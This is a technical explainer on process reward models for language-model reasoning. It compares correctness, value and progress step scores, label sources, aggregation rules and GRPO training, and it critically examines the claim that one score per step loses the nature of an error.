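# Process reward models for reasoning: what a single score per step leaves out, and whether the loss matters

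## What a process reward model scores

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to each step of a solution to a problem, usually one that a language model has written. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions or to train the model that writes them. The first PRMs date from 2022 and worked on school mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into lines and a program can check the answer. As of 2026, similar scores also guide software agents that shop online, repair code and operate desktop applications.

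A process reward model gives each reasoning step a single score. An arithmetic slip and a skipped inference can both score 0.2, and some researchers argue that this discards the information a model would need to correct itself. Others think the format is fine and the problem is the labels, or doubt that step scores are needed when a program can check the final answer. Judging between these views requires knowing what the score is supposed to mean, but researchers use the same name for at least three different quantities.

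### Steps, policies and rewards

Take a simple question: Ann buys 4 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have? A language model might write:

1. Four boxes of 12 hold 4 × 12 = 48 eggs.
2. Taking away the 5 broken ones leaves 43.
3. The answer is 43.

A reasoning solution is divided into steps by convention, usually at line breaks. This caused a problem when Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. Some models broke lines so often that the pieces made no sense alone, and others rarely broke them, so the team had a language model divide the solutions again before the experts saw them.

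The model that writes the solution is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues treat each step as one action. The policy reads the question and the steps so far, then writes the next step.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Here it is 1 for 43 and 0 for anything else. When no reference answer is at hand, developers can train an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict whether the answer is right. A PRM instead returns a score after every step:

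r_t = PRM(question, steps 1 to t)

The step score r_t is a value between 0 and 1 in most designs. The input includes the earlier steps because a step's quality depends on them. For example, "Taking away 5 leaves 43" is correct if the previous result was 48, but not if it was 46.

### Correctness, value and progress

A correctness score is meant to be the probability that a step contains no error. A value score is meant to be the probability that a solution continued from that step ends in the right answer. Unlike correctness, value depends on which policy continues the solution, because a strong policy can reach the right answer from steps where a weak one would fail.

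Progress is the change in value that a step brings. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) made the case for it in *Rewarding Progress*. Writing Q for value, they define the progress of step t as

A_t = Q(after step t) − Q(after step t − 1)

They call this quantity the advantage of the step, since the value before a step is the average over all the next steps the policy might have taken. A positive advantage means the step was better than the policy's average next step.

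Three invented cases show how much the quantities can differ. Suppose we estimate value by sampling eight continuations from the policy at each point and counting the right answers.

| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound step on a very hard problem; successes go from 0 in 8 to 1 in 8 | 1 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| "4 × 12 = 46", which most continuations notice and repair; successes go from 8 in 8 to 6 in 8 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
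| Restating the egg question; 8 in 8 before and after | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The false multiplication scores six times as high on value as the sound step on the hard problem, but lower on both correctness and progress. The idle restatement gets full marks for correctness and none for progress. None of these scores is a mistake, because each measures something different. A reader who sees only "0.75" can't tell what it measures.

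Setlur and colleagues argue for scoring progress using an example of a search that can keep only a limited number of candidates. The search holds two unfinished solutions, one more promising than the other, and samples three next steps from each. Ranking by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from the promising solution, and drops a step from the other solution that raises the chance by 0.20. Value mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position it started from, so they propose ranking by value plus a weighted amount of progress.

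Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress with a separate model, the prover, rather than with the policy being trained. If the policy measured its own progress, training on the result would give the same update as training on the outcome reward alone, because the standard algorithm already computes that quantity. A prover that is too strong solves the problem from any step, and one that is too weak fails from any step, so in both cases every step shows zero progress. Useful provers lie between these extremes, and some are weaker than the policy they help. With verifiers trained on this measure of progress, step-by-step search was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM.

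Correctness is hard to define, though it looks like the plainest of the three notions. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition and proposes two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. It follows that a step is correct as long as at least one correct solution contains it. This makes correctness a special case of value, because it depends only on whether there is any way to succeed from that step. The second axiom also fails on real solutions. Among solutions with right final answers, ProcessBench's experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% of those to MATH (harder competition problems) and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems).

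### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns its scores from labelled steps, so the source of the labels largely settles which quantity it predicts.

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step as negative, neutral or positive. A negative step is wrong or unreasonable. A neutral step is correct and reasonable and contains nothing hard to verify, but does not move the solution forward. A positive step meets the same standards and does move the solution forward. The labels therefore record a rough human judgement of progress as well as correctness. Most of the information about progress was lost when the team scored solutions,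 because it counted neutral steps as positive.

To get more out of each hour of labelling, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The labelled solutions are therefore not a representative sample of what the policy wrote. Only 14.2% of them reach the right answer, although 73.1% of their steps are correct.

Human labels at this level are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with the eight-continuation count from the table above. A language model, the "completer", finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The resulting Monte Carlo label can be soft, which is the share of continuations that succeed, or hard, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a step with one success in eight, the soft label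 is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because two special words, for "has potential" and "no potential", fit a standard language-model pipeline. Under hard labels, all three steps in the table above get a 1, including the false multiplication. Sampling let them label solutions at scale, around 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Later methods required less computation for sampling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to find the first error. Researchers have since argued over the errors in Monte Carlo labels.

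Counting right answers requires a reference answer, which a written proof does not have. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. These labels again record whether a step is correct, but no human assigns them.

### After the first error

Suppose the policy writes 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 5 = 41. The second step subtracts correctly but gets the wrong number because it starts from the first step's error. There is no agreed answer on whether such a step is correct, and research groups have settled the question by convention. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to it, and they conclude that the correctness of the later steps is hard to determine.

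For nearly all of PRM800K, labelling stops at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and marked every step from there on as incorrect, so their label means "the steps so far are correct". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the label this way explicitly. The label applies to the solution up to step t, so it can change from clean to faulty but never back. Under another convention, a later step counts as correct if it does not depend on the faulty one.

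The choice between a strict "steps so far" label and a value matters most when a solution corrects its own error. If the policy writes 46, corrects it to 48 and finishes with 43, the label stays negative to the end while the value climbs back towards 1. A PRM whose training labels stop at the first error still scores the steps after an error, but those scores are extrapolation because it had no labelled examples of such steps. This is why tests of PRMs mostly measure whether they find the first error, and ignore the steps after it.

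### From step scores to a choice

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy writes N solutions, the PRM scores every step of each, and the solution with the highest total verdict wins. That requires aggregation, a rule that turns many step scores into one number. Take two solutions of five steps each:

- Solution A: 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.35, 0.30
- Solution B: 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.25

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
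|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| Product | 0.020 | 0.032 | B |
| Mean | 0.556 | 0.530 | A |
| Sum | 2.78 | 2.65 | A |
| Last step | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |

With the same step scores, which solution wins still depends on the rule used to combine them. Which rule is sensible depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the scores are values, the last one already takes account of everything before it, and multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. The minimum rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The mean lets two excellent opening steps make up for a bad third one, which is odd for mathematics, where one error can make the result wrong.

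Solution A also illustrates the problem from the previous section, because its score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 after the third step. The probability that all steps so far are correct cannot rise as steps are added, so the scores can't be that probability. They could be values, if the policy sometimes repairs its error, or noise, if the training data has no labels for such steps. The mean and the last-step rule both depend on these late scores.

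In practice, the rule can matter less than this example suggests. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of their 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. They chose the product and noted that it slightly disfavours long solutions. Wang and colleagues chose the minimum, although their labels measure potential.

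A PRM can also guide the policy while it is still writing a solution. In beam search, the program keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores them and continues with only the best. This spends little computation on bad starts, but the program can't correct an early misjudgement because it discards solutions without completing them. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues selected after each step and got a final-answer error 1 to 2% higher than when they ranked complete solutions.

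### Step scores in training

Training uses the scores to change the policy itself. The central quantity is again the advantage, which is how much better a solution or step scored than the others it is compared with. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to generate that text and a negative one less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how much the likelihood changes.

Much current work computes it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of solutions to the same question, and each gets a reward. The advantage of a solution is

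(its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four solutions get outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. If all four solutions fail, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than related methods, because the advantages depend on comparison within the group. DeepSeek, for example, drew 64 samples per question.

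*DeepSeekMath* also contains a version for step scores. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, and the advantage at any point in a solution is the sum of the normalised scores from the current step to the end. Suppose the group has two solutions of two steps each, the first with scores 0.9 and 0.9, the second with 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.346, so each 0.9 becomes +0.58 and the 0.1 becomes −1.73. The steps get advantages of +1.15 and +0.58 in the first solution, and −1.15 and −1.73 in the second.

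The two opening steps have the same score, but the update encourages one and discourages the other because the sum includes the scores of later steps. This is reasonable when a step led to the later error, but it wrongly penalizes a sound step that merely came before the error, even though the PRM located the error correctly. Some later methods use the minimum of the remaining scores instead of the sum.

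### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first broad comparison of step-based and answer-based feedback for a language model. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model, and reported two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. One such solution, to a question about face masks, includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but gives the correct answer, 12.

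The kind of feedback barely affected final-answer error. A policy trained to imitate full human solutions had an error of 22.3%, and one trained only on whether its answers were right had 23.5%. Their trace errors differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%, but these numbers are noisy. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if only one did. Reward models lowered both kinds of error. When an ORM picked among 96 solutions from the imitation policy, trace error fell to 4.4% and final-answer error to 14.8%. With a PRM, they fell to 3.5% and 14.1%. Training against the two kinds of model also gave similar final-answer errors, 12.7% for the ORM and 12.9% for the PRM.

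The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer internally, but they warn that this may be specific to grade-school mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The study's design is another reason not to judge PRMs by their near-tie with the ORM. This ORM also scored each step, and the label for every step was whether that one sample reached the correct answer, so its score was in effect a value estimate from a single continuation. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters and was then trained on only 1,560 human-labelled solutions.

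Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with much more data and harder problems. They built their models on GPT-4, never trained the policy with the scores, and measured only how well each reward model picks from a set of solutions. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat the ORM and majority voting (taking the most common answer) at every set size, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

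These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the PRM was trained on solutions chosen to be instructive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller reward models, all trained on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Some models were trained on its labels for each step up to the first error, some on its single label for the whole solution, and some only on whether the final answer was correct. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data.

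This is the better evidence, and I would have called it the best of the period if the annotator had not itself been a PRM. It shows that a reward model learns more from labels that locate an error than from labels that only indicate there is one, when the same annotator provides both.

The same experiment may help reconcile the two studies. A small amount of step labelling worked about as well as a large amount of answer checking, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made.

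### Where step scores are in use in 2026

Mathematics is still the main application of process reward models, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lists code, text, images, robotics and agents. Much of the newest work is on agents, which are language models that act through a long series of clicks, searches or commands. A run may take dozens of actions and end in a single success or failure, so an outcome reward doesn't show which actions mattered.

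The scores often come from a general model that was not trained as a PRM. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds such scores to the advantage when training agents for household and shopping tasks. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), a general model with 27 billion parameters judges the steps of finished runs on desktop software, and its judgements shape the GRPO advantage used to train a smaller model. For software engineering, *Orchard* (2026) uses a written list of criteria to score how well an agent verifies its work along the way. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses PRM-guided tree search to answer questions from retrieved documents.

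Step scores for agents tend to measure value and progress, because mathematical correctness barely applies to actions such as clicks, which are neither true nor false. Lanier (2026) measures progress directly in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model compares successful and failed runs and proposes the stretch of steps that made the difference. The policy then continues several times from just before that stretch and several times from just after it, and the difference in success rates becomes the credit. Averaged over three agent benchmarks, this method gave relative improvements over plain GRPO of 9.91% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.12% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

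*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses the scores only to choose where the policy samples next. The reward that trains the policy still depends on the outcome alone.

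## The argument that one number per step loses the nature of the error

In all of these uses, the PRM passes what it has detected about a step to the policy as one number. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that this loses the nature of the error, and that a more accurate PRM would not help because the loss comes from the output format. They call this an information bottleneck, but that term has an older and rather different meaning, so "scalar bottleneck" is clearer (a scalar is a single number).

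### Entropy and mutual information

The argument rests on two quantities from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity R measures, in bits, how much we learn on average by seeing its value:

H(R) = − Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

The sum is over the possible values r. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. A biased coin flip has less than 1 bit because its result is easier to predict. If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, the 0-or-1 reward for an attempt has an entropy of 0.54 bits.

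Mutual information measures how much seeing one quantity tells us about another:

I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R) = H(R) − H(R|Z)

H(Z|R) is the uncertainty that remains in Z once we know R. The mutual information I(R;Z) equals both H(Z) − H(Z|R) and H(R) − H(R|Z). Since H(R|Z) can't be negative, I(R;Z) is never larger than H(R). A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so on average it can't remove more than one bit of uncertainty about anything.

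### From many errors to one number

Zhang and colleagues argue that a verifier must be many-to-one because it maps the enormous, high-dimensional space of possible written solutions to a single number. Solutions with quite different logical errors can therefore get the same number, and a policy that sees only that number can't tell which error was made.

They then put a limit on how much the number can tell. Let R be the reward and Z the guidance that an all-knowing tutor would give, meaning the true logical steps. Then

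I(R;Z) ≤ H(R)

and for a reward of 0 or 1 the right-hand side is at most 1 bit. Picking out one fault among the many possible ones, and repairing it, takes far more than that. A written explanation has no such low ceiling. For the same reason they criticise TANGO, an earlier system in which the verifier writes out its judgements and the training program then converts them into step scores. In their view the conversion brings the bottleneck back.

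Two 2025 papers make the same case with less mathematics. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* treats the single number as a leftover from older reinforcement learning algorithms, which could process nothing else. People who judge a language model's work mostly write things like "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", which contains both praise and criticism, and no single number expresses both. *LANPO* describes a judge that assesses a complex piece of reasoning and then reduces the assessment to one reward.

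This may be the most persuasive version of the argument. Many verifiers already write an explanation before they give a score, and developers then discard the explanation. This clearly loses information, though it remains to be shown that the policy needed it.

### Two errors in one equation

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the argument with the equation 2x + 5 = 13, whose solution is x = 4. Two wrong next steps get the same score but different comments:

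| Wrong step | Score | Gist of the written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 13 + 5 | 0.2 | The +5 changed sides without changing its sign |
| x = 3 | 0.2 | The steps between the equation and the result are missing |

They label the first an arithmetic error and the second a logical leap, and they call the shared score "representational collapse". They stipulated the scores rather than taking them from a PRM, so the example illustrates what could happen but is not evidence that it does.

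The step in the second row is false as well as abrupt, because substituting x = 3 into 2x + 5 gives 11, not 13. Apart from the word "Incorrect", the sample feedback covers only the missing steps. A policy that followed this feedback would try to derive x = 3 from 2x + 5 = 13, which no valid algebra can do. A second version of the example, later in the same paper, adds that x = 3 is numerically wrong. Written feedback can include the relevant fact, but the verifier still has to supply it.

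Whether the two steps should get the same score also depends on what the score measures. An ideal PRM that scores correctness would give both steps 0, because both are false. If the PRM scores value instead, the two scores could well differ, because after 2x = 18 the policy still has a line to write and may correct the error, whereas x = 3 already looks like a final answer.

Jumping from the equation straight to x = 4 would skip an inference without making any other error. An ideal scorer of either kind would rate that step far above 2x = 18, because it is true and finishes the problem. The two errors in the example share a score largely because both steps are false.

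### What a theory of feedback proves

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical treatment of the idea that richer feedback speeds up learning. In its setting, an agent attempts a task repeatedly and receives feedback in words after each attempt, but never sees the reward. The agent's aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned.

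The agent considers a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which implies a reward for every action. Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The agent can work out which rewards a hypothesis implies.
- It can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far.
- The feedback is unbiased, so that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

The paper measures difficulty with the "transfer eluder dimension". A new attempt counts as independent of earlier ones if two hypotheses closely fit all the earlier feedback but still disagree noticeably about the new attempt's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every attempt is independent of those before it. Roughly, it counts how many times the agent can encounter a reward it couldn't have predicted from earlier feedback. The paper also gives an algorithm, HELiX, whose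 regret grows with the square root of this dimension.

One of their examples is close to the subject of PRMs. The agent must find a hidden solution of L steps, with |S| candidates for each step, and gets a reward only if every step is right. The last column works out the case of ten steps with eight candidates each, ignoring constant factors:

| Feedback after each attempt | Dimension grows as | 10 steps, 8 candidates |
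|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 1,073,741,824 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 80 |
| That position and the correct step | L | 10 |
| The complete correct solution | 1 | 1 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the exponential gain. An agent that knows where the first error is can try candidates for step 1 until the error moves to step 2, then work on step 2, and so on, so it never has to search all combinations. But a PRM that finds the first error provides this same information with one number per step.

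Words help most in the third row, where the saving is a factor of |S|. In real reasoning that factor could be huge, since there are many plausible sentences to try at each step. But the third row requires the correction itself, and naming the kind of error gives less information. If eight error types each pointed to a different eighth of the candidates, naming the type would cut the search at that step by a factor of eight at best.

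Another example makes the point more sharply. The hidden solution is a string of L zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each position as right or wrong. Learning from the reward alone takes on the order of 2^L attempts, while the dimension with feedback is 1. Xu and colleagues present this as an exponential speed-up from language feedback. The feedback consists of L right-or-wrong marks, which is what a PRM with a binary score per step would return. (It is an easy case, because knowing that a binary digit is wrong also gives the correction.)

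In the theory, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from reward if the feedback distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as the reward would. That condition can fail, and the guarantee gets worse as the agent misreads more of the feedback. The dimension is also not a lower bound on difficulty, because it can be infinite even when the feedback states the best action and the problem is trivial.

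The gap between this theory and the training of a policy is wider. The theory describes an agent that keeps track of its hypotheses over many attempts at one task, whereas training changes a model's parameters a little after each batch of problems. In the experiments, which used the games Battleship and Minesweeper, all the agents received the same feedback, so the results compare ways of using feedback, not verbal feedback with scores.

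### How much a row of scores can carry

The 1-bit limit applies to one binary reward. A PRM returns a score for every step, which changes the count considerably. Suppose a solution has ten steps. The first error can be in any of ten places, or there may be none, which makes 11 possibilities. Naming the right one takes at most

log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits

Ten accurate step labels are enough to locate the first error in a ten-step solution. Under the "steps so far" convention, the labels form a run of rights followed by a run of wrongs, so there are 11 possible patterns, one for each step where the first error could occur and one for a solution with no errors.

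Now suppose that there are eight types of error and the policy should also learn the type. That makes 10 × 8 + 1 = 81 possibilities, or

log₂ 81 = 6.34 bits

On these assumptions, the step labels carry a little more than half of the information needed to identify both the location and the type of the first error. The missing 2.88 bits are a real loss, but a much smaller one than the comparison between one bit and a whole language implies.

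Comparing several solutions adds information too. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that, with binary outcome rewards, N independent attempts at a problem carry N times the entropy of one. Eight attempts carry 8 bits in total if the policy solves the problem half the time, and about 4.3 bits if it solves it one time in eight.

#### Noise

All of this assumes accurate labels. Suppose instead that a binary label is right 80% of the time, that good and bad steps are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. The label then carries

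1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits

about the true state of the step, where H(0.2) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Noise has removed 0.72 of the original bit.

Leaving out the error type can lose more or less information than label noise does, depending on how many types there are and how common each is. Only the faulty half of the steps have an error type, so omitting it loses an average of half the type's entropy per step. With eight equally common types, that is 1.5 bits, twice the loss from noise. With two, it is 0.5 bits, less than the loss from noise. The break-even point lies between two and three equally common types. If most errors are of one or two kinds, a developer gains more from making the labels accurate than from making them more detailed.

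Noisy labels and missing detail also do different kinds of harm. When the score omits the type of error, the policy has to search for the fix, while a wrong label pushes the policy away from a good step. Written feedback doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels, because a verifier that misjudges one step in five will also produce fluent explanations of errors that don't exist.

#### Dimensions

The argument is also wrong that a map from texts to numbers must be many-to-one. Texts are countable, so one could list them by length and then alphabetically, and give each its own number. The difference in dimension therefore doesn't force texts to share a score, but finite precision does, because a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) derives in one line the general rule that a variable can't carry more bits than the logarithm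 of its number of possible values.

This ceiling is high enough for a single step. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.66 bits. Stating that a step is correct, or that it has one of eight types of error, takes at most 3.17 bits. In principle, a score of 0.21 could mean a sign error and 0.22 a skipped inference.

Nothing in the training of a PRM produces such a code. Developers train it on right-or-wrong targets, for which the ideal output is the probability that the step is right. Two steps with the same probability of being right should therefore get the same score, even if their errors differ. Because this follows from the training target, developers could change it by adding further targets and still use numbers.

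#### Whether bits are the right measure

A more basic objection is to measuring feedback in bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a mathematical problem has one determined answer, the question already contains all the information about that answer, so H(answer | question) = 0. The policy has the question but lacks the ability to extract the answer, and Shannon's measure does not account for the computation involved. If the ideal guidance Z is also fixed by the problem, then neither a score nor an essay can add any information about it in Shannon's sense.

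Their experiments show that the amount of information in a reward is only loosely related to the result of training. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released language model, on identical solutions with identical random rewards, which contain no information about correctness. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and ended at 9.5% accuracy in its best run. The later one gained 4.5 points on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The best of 16 runs overstates the typical result, but random rewards should not produce such a gain at all if the information in the reward limited what training could achieve. Much of what training brings out comes from the prompt and the model's existing abilities.

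*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle. When a model learns to predict text, each token (a word or piece of a word) can supply up to log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token solution could supply around 16,600 bits, while a binary reward for the same solution supplies one. By this measure, reinforcement learning for language models should hardly work, yet its successes have kept growing.

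The bound I(R;Z) ≤ H(R) is true, but it limits only what a policy can learn about the correct steps from the reward alone. No policy learns only from the reward, so the bound can't show that step scores are inadequate, though they may still be.

### An older information bottleneck

The phrase "information bottleneck" comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, where it is the name of a technique. Given a signal X and something we want to know about it, Y, the method looks for a short code T that keeps as much information about Y as possible and drops the rest. If X is a photograph of a face and Y is the person's name, T should keep the shape of the nose and drop the lighting. A common way to write the aim is to minimise

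I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where a larger β puts more weight on keeping what is relevant. As the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains, T can never contain more information about Y than X did, so the art lies in choosing what to discard.

Compression is the goal in Tishby's information bottleneck principle but the problem in the scalar bottleneck argument. Some papers confuse the two. For example, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses Tishby's principle to explain why written critiques should work better than numerical rewards. Its formula states that a policy's input contains much more information about the best action when it includes critiques. This is an assumption about the critiques and does not involve Tishby's trade-off between compression and relevance.

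Under Tishby's principle, whether a score loses relevant information depends on Y, which here is what a developer wants to learn from the score. If the developer only wants to know whether a step is correct, an accurate probability of correctness keeps all the relevant information in the step, even though it leaves out the type of error. The same score discards nearly everything useful for repairing the step.

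### What selection needs

Best-of-N needs only a ranking of the candidates. If two verifiers rank them in the same order, the program makes the same choice, even if one verifier returns only numbers and the other explains its judgment of each solution. Choosing one of eight solutions conveys at most 3 bits. Writing an explanation might help a verifier judge more accurately, which would be a reason to have verifiers reason before they score, but the final number would still be enough to make the choice.

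Ranking candidate steps by score doesn't help when all of them are bad. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they selected after each step instead of after complete solutions. The first author looked through problems on which this did worse and found that a valid next step often existed, but none of the sampled continuations contained it. Often they all made the same mistake. The team suggested, but didn't try, giving the policy the steps that the reward model had rejected. The policy would then have more information than a score, but still no explanation of what was wrong with those steps.

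### What training needs

In training, the score affects the policy through the advantage. Zhang and colleagues write the update for a solution with steps z₁ to z_T as

Σ ∇ log G(z_t | question, earlier steps) × A_t

G is the policy, A_t is the advantage of step t, and ∇ log G is the change in the policy's parameters that would most increase the probability of that step. The text the policy sampled determines the direction of the update, and the advantage sets only its sign and size.

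So two errors with the same score still lead to different updates. Suppose the policy has reached 2x + 5 = 13 and there are only three possible next steps. The table shows the change in each step's logit, the raw value that the policy converts into a probability. In each of the two middle columns, the policy samples one wrong step, with an advantage of −1. In the last column, it samples each of the three steps once, and GRPO computes the advantages from scores of 1 for the correct step and 0.2 for each error.

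| Next step | Probability | Only "2x = 18" sampled | Only "x = 3" sampled | All three sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 8 (correct) | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.41 |
| 2x = 18 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.71 |
| x = 3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.71 |

When the policy samples only 2x = 18, the update discourages that step alone, but it encourages the other error, x = 3, exactly as much as the correct step. When the policy samples only x = 3, the update encourages 2x = 18 more than the correct step, because 2x = 18 was more likely to begin with. A low score has no direction in the sense that it moves probability away from the error and spreads it over every other step, good or bad.

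In the last column, both errors still score 0.2, but the update favours the right step because the policy wrote it and it scored higher than the others. The update doesn't require information about the kind of error if the group contains a correct alternative. Limiting feedback to a single score per step therefore matters most on hard problems, where correct alternatives are rare.

### When every sample fails

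If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 1%, all attempts fail 92% of the time in a group of eight and 53% of the time in a group of 64. When all attempts fail, outcome rewards give every attempt in the group an advantage of zero. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) measures how informative a problem is by p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero for problems the policy never solves or always solves.

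Zhang and colleagues build much of their case on these problems, on which they write that all methods with scalar rewards get exactly zero gradient. That is true of outcome rewards. It need not be true of step scores. Take two solutions of two steps each, both with wrong answers. In the first, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1: a sound start followed by an error. In the second, both scores are 0.1. With the step-score version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, the advantages are:

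| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | +1.15 | −0.58 |
| Second solution | −1.15 | −0.58 |

The update encourages the sound opening and discourages the rest, although neither solution reached the answer.

The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for earlier systems of the TANGO type allows the same thing. It mixes two advantages:

A_t = (1 − α) × A_outcome + α × A_step

If every attempt fails, the first term is zero, but the second is nonzero unless all the step scores are also equal. The weight α shrinks exponentially during training, so the remaining signal weakens but doesn't vanish. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gradient is exactly zero for every scalar method.

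A nonzero signal may still be a poor one. Step scores can make a good beginning more common, which gives the policy more chances to find the next step, but they can't supply a step that the policy never writes. When every solution in the group is wrong, no correct solution can outweigh the PRM's misjudgements, so the update depends entirely on the quality of its scores. Zhang and colleagues leave step scores out of their method because such scores are hard to align with the true outcome.

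Written feedback can help here because it changes what the policy samples. Given a critique that the 5 should be subtracted, the policy may write 2x = 8 when it would not have before. The reward in their method still depends only on whether the new attempt reaches the right answer, but the feedback makes a correct attempt more likely. If all the new attempts fail as well, the advantages are again zero.

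More informative feedback isn't always better for training, either. The most informative feedback is the answer itself, which a policy can copy without learning to solve the problem. *LANPO* lists such information leakage among the main obstacles to training with language feedback.

### Three meanings of "collapse"

In the equation example, Zhang and colleagues use "representational collapse" to mean that a PRM gives different errors the same score. This is a property of the PRM's output, and one could test for it by comparing the scores given to several types of error.

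Elsewhere in machine learning, the same phrase refers to a model's internal features, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. Features collapse when different inputs produce nearly the same list. Equal scores don't imply such a collapse. Suppose the features of one error are (3, 1), those of another are (1, 3), and the last layer adds the two numbers. Both errors score 4, but their features differ, and another layer could tell them apart. Detecting this kind of collapse requires examining the features themselves.

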